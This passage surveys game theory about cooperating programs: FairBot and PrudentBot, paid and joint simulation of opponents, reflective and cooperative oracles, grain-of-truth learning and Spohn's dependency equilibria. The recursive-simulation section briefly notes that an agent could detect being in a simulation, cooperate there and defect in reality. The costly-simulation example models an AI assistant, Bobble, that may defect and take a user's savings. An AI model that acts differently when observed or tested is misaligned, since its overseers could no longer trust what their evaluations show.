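ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so it fails PrudentBot's DefectBot test, and the original PrudentBot defects against it. With the common table, PrudentBot then gets 3ε and ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε. Oesterheld changes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Assuming that PA+1 is consistent, the two programs then cooperate exactly when θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, they cooperate at θ = 0.99, and PrudentBot still exploits CooperateBot.

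These results assume unlimited proof searches. They show that two programmers can choose quite different methods and their programs can still cooperate, which is not possible with CliqueBot. But the match with PrudentBot shows that a program has to tolerate small irregularities in the other program's method.

Whether simulation or proof search takes less computation depends on the opponent. Filan objected that long chains of simulations are wasteful, since the length of a Löbian proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise that two ε-grounded FairBots are playing and work out the result without running the chain. Proof search needs shortcuts too if it is to be fast, and a simulating program that meets a proof-based one has to run its opponent's proof search.

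Unlike a search with a proof budget, which always halts, ε-grounded FairBot can run forever. It halts with probability 1 against its copy, but if its opponent runs forever, it usually does too. This case needs an outside rule, such as counting a program that doesn't halt as defecting.

Simulation has an advantage over proof when the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which a program can run even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. However, a simulation shows only one possible run of a randomising opponent, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

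### Paying to simulate the other player

In many situations only one side can simulate the other, and simulation has a cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this case. In its example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes both the savings and the earnings, $150,000 in total. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and turns the offer down.

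Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, Bobble, and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium she still turns the offer down without simulating. In another, Bobble defects with probability 7%, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble. Trusting Bobble without simulating saves her the $7,000 fee but carries a 7% risk of losing $100,000, an average loss of $7,000, so she is indifferent between the two. Bobble is also indifferent, because it gets $25,000 by cooperating, and by defecting it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate, which averages $25,000. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

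A lower fee makes Bobble defect less often. With a fee of $1,000, Bobble defects with probability 1%. The fee doesn't change how often Alice simulates, because her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when simulating the other player barely reduces the simulator's payoff, and the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both. In other games, simulation can harm both players. In one of their examples, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them protects the money with a password. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, that partner will steal the money, so the password's owner refuses to start the project.

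In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of simulation doesn't change the outcome. The model assumes that the simulator always chooses the best reply to what they learn, and defecting is the best reply to either action. ε-grounded FairBot can achieve cooperation because its code commits it to copying the opponent, while a player free to choose after the simulation would defect.

### Watching simulations together

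*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows how players who remain free to choose could still cooperate. The agents jointly watch a simulation of themselves playing the game, and then act. If there is only one simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are in the real game and that nobody will respond to their action, so they defect.

The simulated agents therefore also watch a simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a probability ε that the device doesn't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The deepest pair of agents acts first, and each pair above it sees everything that happened below. Only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

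Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen someone defect, in which case it defects. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability ε, in which case it would gain 1 by defecting, given the common table. With probability 1 − ε it is in a simulation, and its defection would lead the real pair to defect and get 0 each instead of 2. It does best to cooperate if 2(1 − ε) is at least ε, which means ε is at most 2/3, the same bound as for ε-grounded FairBot.

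Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, so some equilibria are unfair. For example, one agent could have to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten.

Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent should assign to being at a particular point in such a chain when several points look alike. Most of the proposed rules give the same answer here, because by the time an agent acts, it knows how many simulations lie below it, and no other point in the chain has the same number.

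Kovarik and colleagues stress that this differs from superrationality. Their agents cooperate because the agents simulating them may see what they do, so the argument works even for someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It requires that agents can't tell a simulation from reality. A capable agent might detect the difference, for example by running an experiment the simulation can't reproduce. It could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

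## Oracles that let agents predict each other consistently

Game theorists usually assume that each player knows the probabilities of the other's actions, without explaining how the player could work them out. If each player's action depends on a prediction of the other's, correct predictions might not exist. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proved that such predictions do exist if all the players can consult a certain idealised device, which sometimes answers at random.

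### Why no ordinary program can do this

Any program that predicts whether other programs will output 0 or 1 must sometimes give a wrong answer, or no answer, about programs that run it. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite of the prediction. Any answer the predictor gives about this program is therefore wrong.

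The same problem arises in Matching Pennies, a game where two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If player 1 chooses heads, player 2 predicts this and chooses tails. But player 1 would predict that and choose tails instead. For any pair of choices, one player would do better by switching.

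Giving the players more powerful machines doesn't solve the problem. A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, could predict every ordinary program. But it couldn't in general predict another player that also used a halting oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it also takes part in the game.

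### Answering at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability above a given fraction p. M must, with probability 1, output 0 or 1 after finitely many steps.

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
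- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

Let Liar be a program that queries the oracle about whether Liar outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, Liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were 1, Liar would never output 1, so the oracle should have answered no. If x were 0, Liar would always output 1, so the oracle should have answered yes. For any other x, the oracle answers at random, which the rules allow only if Liar outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. So x must be ½.

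The oracle still gives almost complete information about Liar. It always answers yes for a threshold of 0.49 and no for 0.51, and answers at random only for 0.5. The oracle also stays consistent if the program uses a different threshold. With 0.3, for example, the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, and its answers affect the programs that the questions are about. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists.

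1. Describe a possible oracle by an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list gives the probability of a yes to each question and an estimate, for each program, of the probability that it outputs 1.
2. Correct the answers. The new probability of a yes is 1 if the estimate for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the estimate equals p, any number from 0 to 1 counts as a correction.
3. Correct the estimates by following each program for one step. If the program flips a coin, its new estimate is the average of the estimates for its two possible continuations. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability of a yes. If it stops, the new estimate is its output.
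4. Find a list that is a correction of itself. Its answers then fit its estimates, and its estimates fit what the programs do, so it describes a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that every list has a correction, that any average of two corrections is also a correction, and that corrections have no gaps. Random answers make it possible to meet these requirements. As the estimate for Liar falls past ½, the correct answer jumps from yes to no. Requiring a definite answer at ½ would leave a gap where the solution lies, and allowing every mixture of yes and no fills it.

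The proof doesn't show how to find the answers, but Fallenstein and colleagues show that for some finite sets of questions, they can be found by computing a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game. This method works if the programs consult the oracle only about questions in the set, and at most B times each. With n questions, the game has n(2B + 1) players. For Liar, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

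### Perfect prediction and mutual defection

An agent with two actions can find the better one by asking the oracle a single question. After rescaling its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, it considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2.

On average, this is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with a probability above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if not. E gets the payoffs by running a model of the whole situation, including the other agents, with the agent's own action filled in. This causes no regress because each other agent also makes just one oracle query. The agent needs no separate list of players because the others are part of its environment, like rocks or clouds.

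In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let action 1 be cooperating. The payoffs in the common table range from −1 to 3, so rescaling divides every difference by 4. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating gives a payoff 1 lower than defecting, and rescaling turns this difference into −¼. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (−¼ + 1)/2 = 3/8, so the oracle has to answer no. Both agents defect and get 0.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose player 2 chooses heads with probability h. Player 1 wins with probability h by choosing heads and 1 − h by choosing tails, so the formula gives h. If h were above ½, player 1 would always choose heads and player 2 would always choose tails, so h would be 0. If h were below ½, player 1 would always choose tails and player 2 heads, so h would be 1. So h must be ½, and by the same reasoning player 1 also chooses heads with probability ½, which is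 the game's only Nash equilibrium. Both actions are then equally good for each player, and the oracle's random answers decide between them.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions consistently. Every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

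These agents predict each other as well as possible, but they still defect. When comparing its actions, each agent changes its own action in the model and holds the other's probability of cooperating fixed. This is causal decision theory, and Hofstadter's friend Nagel reasoned the same way.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents above know which programs they are playing against. In a repeated game, agents could instead start with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the others might use, and update it as they watch the others play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if they maximise expected payoff and their priors contain a grain of truth. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

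The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy π_t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The strategy π_∞ is grim trigger. A player who is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply that is also one of them, so two such players can both have a grain of truth. If their priors also include tit-for-tat, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. An agent usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it reasons about, which is a problem when they are agents of the same kind.

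Leike and colleagues solve this by taking all the strategies that a program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. These include every computable strategy, and they also include the best replies:

1. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that can consult the oracle. Some of these programs may never produce an output. The oracle fills the gap by dividing the missing probability among the possible outputs.
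2. The agent uses this prediction to estimate what each action is worth, then asks the oracle which action is worth more. It can't settle this by calculating the two values ever more precisely, because if they were equal it would never finish.

The agent is therefore itself a program that consults the oracle, so its strategy is already in the class.

Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. An ordinary algorithm can produce approximations that converge to such an oracle, although nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. At stage k, the algorithm considers the first k questions and rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that this shows to be inconsistent. It then adds the next question, and backtracks if no answer fits. The search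 never runs out of possibilities, because a reflective oracle exists. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the algorithm backtracks to it only finitely often.

This also shows that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to compute a limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself and then do the opposite. The program would behave deterministically, so a random answer could not remove the contradiction.

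### What converges

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Leike and Taylor, who are coauthors, now say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper solves it by constructing a prior that is itself a strategy in the class and contains a grain of truth whichever strategies in the class the other players use. The same methods give an agent consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

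The convergence results cover two situations:

- **A known repeated game.** The players know their own payoffs, see all past actions and maximise expected payoff using this prior. For any margin ε above 0, there is with probability 1 a round after which play looks almost the same as in an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.
- **An unknown game.** The players may not know the rules, or even that other players exist. For any ε above 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. The players in this result use Thompson sampling: each picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

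Players who maximise expected payoff in an unknown game may never experiment. Leike and colleagues describe two players in repeated Matching Pennies who are each nearly certain that departing from their routine would earn them 0 forever. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one-third. Either could win every round by changing its routine, but neither ever tries. Thompson sampling makes players explore enough to discover such mistakes.

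Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no large class of strategies could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, showed that players generally fail to reach equilibrium if small random amounts are added to their payoffs. In Matching Pennies, the two actions would then almost never have exactly the same value, so a player who maximises expected payoff would not randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their players consider only countably many possibilities, which excludes arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also choose how to complete programs that never produce an output, which lets it make the two actions exactly equal in value.

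### Why the players may still defect forever

Neither result determines which equilibrium the players reach, and constant defection is always an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Consider an example that uses the common table, where each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each player believes the other uses π_∞ with probability w and otherwise defects in every round.

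Mutual cooperation forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and cooperating once with a constant defector loses 1. A player therefore expects 20w − (1 − w) from starting with cooperation and 3w from starting with defection, since even π_∞ cooperates with a defector only in the first round. Cooperating is better only if w is above 1/18, or about 5.6%.

If w is 5% for both players, both defect in the first round, and each concludes that the other always defects. Each prior assigns 95% probability to what the other player actually does, so it contains much more than a grain of truth, and the players are in equilibrium from the start. If w is 6%, both cooperate forever. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies in both cases.

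Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Players who use it learn to respond well to what the others do, but they typically don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Stable cooperation in a repeated game depends on one such prediction, that defecting would provoke punishment.

All these results require the players to consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and sharing one ensures that everyone uses the same consistent set of predictions. Players who can't communicate would have no obvious way to agree on one. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

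### Choosing the best consistent answers

A shared oracle that selects one consistent set of predictions could select one that is good for the players. Garrabrant (2017) proposed this in *Cooperative Oracles*, the first in a series of forum posts on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

A cooperative oracle doesn't help players who maximise expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is their only consistent outcome. Suppose instead that each player, like ProbabilisticFairBot, cooperates with the same probability as the other. A program can do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperating if the oracle answers that the opponent's probability of cooperating is above that number. Every shared probability p is then consistent, and each player's expected payoff is 2p under the common payoff table. A cooperative oracle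 selects p = 1, so both players cooperate and get 2, and the programs need no default action.

Another post in the series, also called *Cooperative Oracles*, replaces this rule with fair sets. A player's fair set contains the outcomes that the player does not count as exploitation. Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate. Row's fair set could contain every outcome with p ≤ q, and Column's every outcome with q ≤ p. Only outcomes with p = q are in both sets, and p = q = 1 is the best of them for both players. Row is also safe against other opponents, because its payoff of 3q − p is at least 2q whenever p ≤ q, and so never falls below 0.

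Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the fair sets have an outcome in common if three conditions hold. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one acceptable reply, and the average of any two acceptable replies must also be acceptable. Each fair set must also contain its own boundary. The common outcomes then form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest total payoff and is therefore Pareto-optimal among them.

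Requiring the oracle to be Pareto-optimal excludes nothing, because a single oracle has to serve all programs at once. For every program with a given set of preferences, another has exactly the opposite preferences, so any change that benefits one harms the other. Every reflective oracle is therefore Pareto-optimal. A third post, also titled *Cooperative Oracles*, illustrates this by adding an onlooker to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The onlooker has no actions, and its payoff is minus the sum of the players' payoffs, or −2(p + q) with the common table. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation now harms the onlooker, so an oracle that selects mutual defection also counts as Pareto-optimal.

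Garrabrant solves this by considering only the programs that a computation depends on. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about that program, directly or through other programs. The two players query the oracle about each other but not about the onlooker, so the onlooker's preferences don't count in their game. The resulting condition is called stratified Pareto optimality. The series also extends it to infinitely many agents, using a weaker condition that limits of stratified optima satisfy.

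### What remained unsolved

A cooperative oracle chooses only among outcomes consistent with the players' rules. Suppose Row cooperates with the same probability as Column, while Column cooperates with a probability 0.1 below Row's, or never if that would be negative. The only consistent outcome is mutual defection, so both players lose all the gains from cooperation even though Column's rule is only slightly less cooperative than Row's.

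Fair sets also leave some matches undecided. If Column always cooperates, every value of p is in Row's fair set. Row gets 3 − p and Column gets 3p − 1, so raising p helps Column and hurts Row. Every value is therefore Pareto-optimal, and the oracle could select any of them. An earlier post, *Reflective oracles and superationality*, had a similar problem with ambiguous outcomes. It discussed making a program more demanding, which worked against some simple opponents but made mutual defection a possible outcome when the program played its own copy.

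Players may also disagree about what is fair. The post on fair sets builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea for handling such disagreements without being exploited. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $100, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The responder considers $50 fair and rejects any lower offer x with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). A proposer who offers $40 gets $60 five times out of six, for an average of $50, the same as from an even split. The proposer therefore gains nothing by making an unfair offer, but the two still reach a deal most of the time. The method doesn't determine what the responder should consider fair, a problem Garrabrant calls "still wide open".

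In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant also calls the definition of dependence "clunky" because it is based on which queries a program makes, regardless of whether the answers affect what the program does. If Row's program queried the oracle about the onlooker but didn't use the answer, the onlooker's preferences would count again, and mutual defection would again be Pareto-optimal.

He later stopped the series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. Years later, a reader asked whether the paper existed, and he replied that he did not intend to return to the subject. Other posts continued the work. The existence proof had dealt with players' strategies, and *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* reports that it was successfully translated to the space of possible oracles, but that a further step had problems.

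*Distributed Cooperation* proposes a way for the players to find a Pareto-optimal outcome themselves. It divides the combinations of strategies into small cells, and each player ranks the cells by the payoff at their midpoints. Players then rule out the cells they like least by adopting rules that are inconsistent with every point in those cells. The procedure reassigns the excluded cells at random, so that each player takes over ruling out some that others rejected. The post proves that this can continue until one cell remains. No other cell is better for someone and worse for nobody, because every player would have ranked such a cell higher, so it could not have been ruled out first.

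However, a commenter on the post pointed out that the procedure compares only the midpoints of cells. It could choose a cell whose midpoint gives three players 2, 2 and 3, even though another cell's midpoint gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, and a point close to that one gives them 100, 100 and 3. The second cell doesn't count as an improvement because the third player loses a tiny amount at its midpoint, and smaller cells don't guarantee a better result. The post's author accepted the objection and suggested a weaker goal, an outcome that no other outcome improves on for every player by more than a small margin.

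## Dependency equilibria, in which one's act is evidence of the other's

The agents with reflective oracles defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each holds the other's probability of cooperating fixed while comparing its own two actions. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn questioned this step. If Row thinks Column is more likely to cooperate when Row does, Row could use a different probability of Column cooperating for each of its own actions. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn, 2003), he proposed the dependency equilibrium, an equilibrium concept for players who reason this way. He developed it further in a shorter paper, *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007), where he writes that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

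### What an action causes and what it indicates

Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so Row uses the same probability of Column cooperating for both actions, and defecting comes out 1 ahead. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how well you would expect to do if you learned that you were taking it. Let a be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates, and b the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. With the common table, Row expects

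- 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1 from cooperating, and
- 3b from defecting.

Cooperating is better when 3a − 1 > 3b, or a − b > 1/3. This threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating, 1, divided by what the player gains if the other cooperates, 3. In Spohn's table that gain is 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

The correlation doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose Column makes the same choice as Row with probability r, whichever choice Row makes. Then a = r and b = 1 − r, and Row should cooperate if r is above 2/3. But a high probability that Column cooperates isn't enough. If Column cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what Row does, a and b are both 0.9, and Row expects 1.7 from cooperating and 2.7 from defecting.

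A correlated equilibrium also allows the players' choices to depend on each other, but the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. If a signal recommends cooperating, Row compares an expected payoff of 3a − 1 for cooperating with 3a for defecting. In a dependency equilibrium, Row compares 3a − 1 with 3b, because defecting would change Row's estimate of what Column does.

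### The definition

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution p over the players' actions. Spohn interprets these probabilities as the players' beliefs, not as deliberate randomising. Write p(CD) for the probability that Row cooperates and Column defects, and similarly for the other outcomes. Then

a = p(CC) / (p(CC) + p(CD)) and b = p(DC) / (p(DC) + p(DD)).

In any two-player game, Row's conditional expected payoff from an action i is

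V(i) = Σₖ p(k | i) u(i, k),

where k runs through Column's actions, p(k | i) is the probability of k given i, and u(i, k) is what Row gets. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that Row takes with positive probability has the highest V among all of Row's actions, and the same is true for Column.

This definition does not work when an action has probability 0. If mutual cooperation is certain, Row never defects, so b is 0 divided by 0. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach p and give every outcome a positive probability. He calculates the conditional payoffs for each distribution and applies the condition to their limits. If at least one such sequence meets the condition, p is a dependency equilibrium.

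Mutual cooperation passes this test. For each integer r ≥ 3, let p(DD) = 1/r, p(CD) = p(DC) = 1/r², and p(CC) = 1 − 1/r − 2/r².

| r | p(CC) | a | b | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.88 | 0.989 | 0.091 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| **100** | 0.9898 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| **limit** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Defections become rare along this sequence, but when Row does defect, Column almost always defects too. Spohn uses the same idea to prove more generally that any pair of actions that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. He mixes the pair with a small probability of the Nash equilibrium, so a player who deviates from the pair expects the other to be playing the Nash equilibrium as well.

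Other sequences with the same limit give a different answer. If each player defects independently with probability 1/r, the distributions also approach mutual cooperation, but b approaches 1 and the expected payoff from defecting approaches 3. Spohn's definition requires only that some sequence works. It therefore identifies beliefs that would make cooperation rational, but doesn't show that the players have those beliefs. Whether cooperation is rational for Row in this case depends on what Row thinks its own defection would indicate about the other player's act, even though Row is certain not to defect.

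Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If each player cooperates independently with probability 1/r, then a and b both approach 0 as r grows, so the expected payoff approaches −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

Rapoport's argument from similarity is a special case. If Row is certain that the two choices match, then a = 1 and b = 0, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium that fits this belief. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick because it lacks a theory of rational choice. It is also unclear how to apply the argument when the players are in different positions, a case his definition covers.

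### All the equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A player who might take either action must expect the same payoff from both, so a − b has to be exactly 1/3. Let s be Row's overall probability of cooperating and t be Column's. Some algebra gives

a − b = (p(CC) − st) / (s(1 − s)).

For Column the numerator is the same and the denominator is t(1 − t). Both fractions must equal 1/3, so s(1 − s) = t(1 − t), which means t = s or t = 1 − s.

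| | t = s | t = 1 − s |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | s(1 + 2s)/3 | 4s(1 − s)/3 |
| **Only Row cooperates** | 2s(1 − s)/3 | s(4s − 1)/3 |
| **Only Column cooperates** | 2s(1 − s)/3 | (1 − s)(3 − 4s)/3 |
| **Both defect** | (1 − s)(3 − 2s)/3 | 4s(1 − s)/3 |
| **Possible values of s** | 0 to 1 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| **Row's expected payoff** | 2s | 3 − 4s |
| **Column's expected payoff** | 2s | 4s − 1 |

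The equilibria with t = s run from mutual defection at s = 0 to mutual cooperation at s = 1. In these, the players get equal payoffs, which take every value from 0 to 2. In the equilibria with t = 1 − s, the players' payoffs add up to 2, and at the extremes one player gets all of it. There are no other equilibria, and Spohn found the corresponding two families for his table.

A player can't get less than 0 in any of these equilibria, because defecting guarantees at least that much. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, an undated manuscript with the same main title, prove in general that no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than their security level, the most they can guarantee themselves with a single action. They also extend Spohn's result about Nash equilibria by showing that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as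 some dependency equilibrium does. Players who maximise conditional expected payoff can therefore always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome.

However, players can also get stuck in a very poor dependency equilibrium. In a game that Spohn and colleagues call Hi-Lo, two players each get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. If both are certain that their choices will differ, each expects 0 from either option. Neither has a reason to prefer one option over the other, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

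The concept is similarly permissive about bargaining. Suppose a proposer can divide $4 equally or keep $3, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The equal split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer believes a greedy offer would go together with a rejection. This fits experiments in which people make roughly fair offers. But Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that if the proposer can choose among many divisions, every one is a dependency equilibrium, so the concept doesn't explain why people choose fair ones.

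A rule that rational players always choose a Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium could narrow down the set. Under this rule, players must cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual cooperation gives both of them at least as much as any other equilibrium in the table. Spohn and colleagues mention the rule but leave open the general problem of choosing between equilibria.

### The shape of the set in other games

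Mathematicians have studied dependency equilibria with algebraic geometry, which describes the solutions of polynomial equations. If both of Row's actions have the same conditional payoff in the common table, multiplying out the fractions gives

(2p(CC) − p(CD)) (p(DC) + p(DD)) = 3p(DC) (p(CC) + p(CD)).

Column has an equation of the same form, with p(CD) and p(DC) swapped. The solutions of these equations, including solutions in complex numbers, form the Spohn variety of the game. The equilibria that give every outcome a positive probability are exactly the solutions in which all four numbers are positive and add up to 1.

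A generic game is any game whose payoffs don't satisfy certain special equations. If n players have d₁, …, dₙ actions, a joint distribution has d₁ × … × dₙ − 1 free numbers, and in a generic game the equilibrium conditions remove d₁ + … + dₙ − n of them. The difference is the dimension of the variety. With two players and two actions each, the dimension is 3 − 2 = 1, so the variety is a curve. With ten actions each, it is 99 − 18 = 81. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) proves that the real solutions of a generic game have the same dimension, so allowing complex numbers doesn't overstate it. A generic game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, so dropping the assumption that players act independently makes the predictions much less specific, especially when players have many actions.

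Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory*, examine games with two players and two actions each. A generic game of this kind gives an elliptic curve, a type of smooth curve. They propose treating two such games as equivalent if their curves have the same j-invariant, a number used to classify elliptic curves. This classification has no direct bearing on how anyone should play the games.

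The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception, because its curve splits into two simpler curves, given by the two columns of the table above. They cross at s = 1/2. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection, so Spohn's result doesn't depend on the payoffs he chose.

### Two definitions for actions with probability zero

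Portakal and Windisch's definition differs from Spohn's when some actions have probability 0. They require all of a player's actions to have equal conditional payoffs in the limit, whereas Spohn only requires that an unused action is no better than the ones in use. They also allow sequences with negative or complex entries, as long as the limit is a real probability distribution.

Their definition counts all four pure outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma as dependency equilibria, including the one where Row cooperates and Column defects. Row gets −1 there, so defecting would also have to give Row −1. That requires 3b = −1, which means Column would have to cooperate with probability −1/3. A sequence with negative entries can satisfy this equation, but no player could believe in a negative probability. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome and is the better guide to what rational players might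 do.

Requiring equality can also exclude a Nash equilibrium. If one of Row's actions always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, no sequence can make these payoffs equal, although Row can sensibly choose the action that pays 2. Portakal and Windisch give examples of this kind, but prove that in generic games every Nash equilibrium meets their definition. Spohn's definition has no such exceptions, at least in games with two players and two actions each, and Kidambi and colleagues give a full proof for those games.

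### Dependence between some players but not others

In a game with many players, some might have correlated choices while others act independently. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) represents this with a graph in which each player is a point and a line between two players allows their choices to depend on each other directly. If every path between two players runs through a third, their choices must be independent once the third player's choice is known. Players still maximise conditional expected payoff, and the resulting equilibria are called conditional independence equilibria.

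A graph without lines gives Nash equilibria, and a graph with every possible line gives dependency equilibria. For three players with two actions each, the corresponding variety of a generic game has dimension 0 with no lines, 1 with one, 2 with two and 4 with all three. Each additional dependence therefore enlarges the set of candidate equilibria.

A little dependence between players' choices can create equilibria that don't exist when they choose independently. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which one player has four actions and the other two have two each. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives every action a positive probability, but if the two players with two actions can correlate their choices, there is a line of equilibria that do. In another three-player game, partial coordination between two players produces equilibria that are better for all three than the Nash equilibrium.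 These results concern only equilibria in which every outcome has a positive probability, so they don't directly cover cases where players are certain to cooperate.

### Players who don't know each other's type

Spohn's players know each other's options and payoffs. Treutlein (2023) drops this assumption in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He studies agents in causally disconnected parts of a very large universe who have different values and don't know exactly who else exists. They might cooperate because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose.

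Treutlein uses a Bayesian game, in which each player has a type that specifies their values and circumstances. Players know their own type and assign probabilities to the others' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does what is best given these probabilities and the other types' strategies. Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to these games by having each type maximise its expected payoff conditional on its own action. He also allows continuous choices, such as how to divide resources between one's own goals and someone else's.

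His folk theorem generalises Spohn's result by showing that any Pareto improvement over a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. If the players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Bayesian Nash equilibria, so all the additional cooperation comes from correlation between their actions.

A variant of the common table illustrates the theorem. Suppose each player is, with probability h, a helper, who can give up 1 to give the other player 3, and otherwise has nothing to offer. Without correlation, no helper gives and everyone gets 0. If all helpers give, a helper expects 3h − 1 and a player with nothing to offer expects 3h. This is a dependency equilibrium when h is above 1/3, because every type then expects more than 0. It is not one when h is below 1/3, because a helper would expect less than the 0 guaranteed by refusing.

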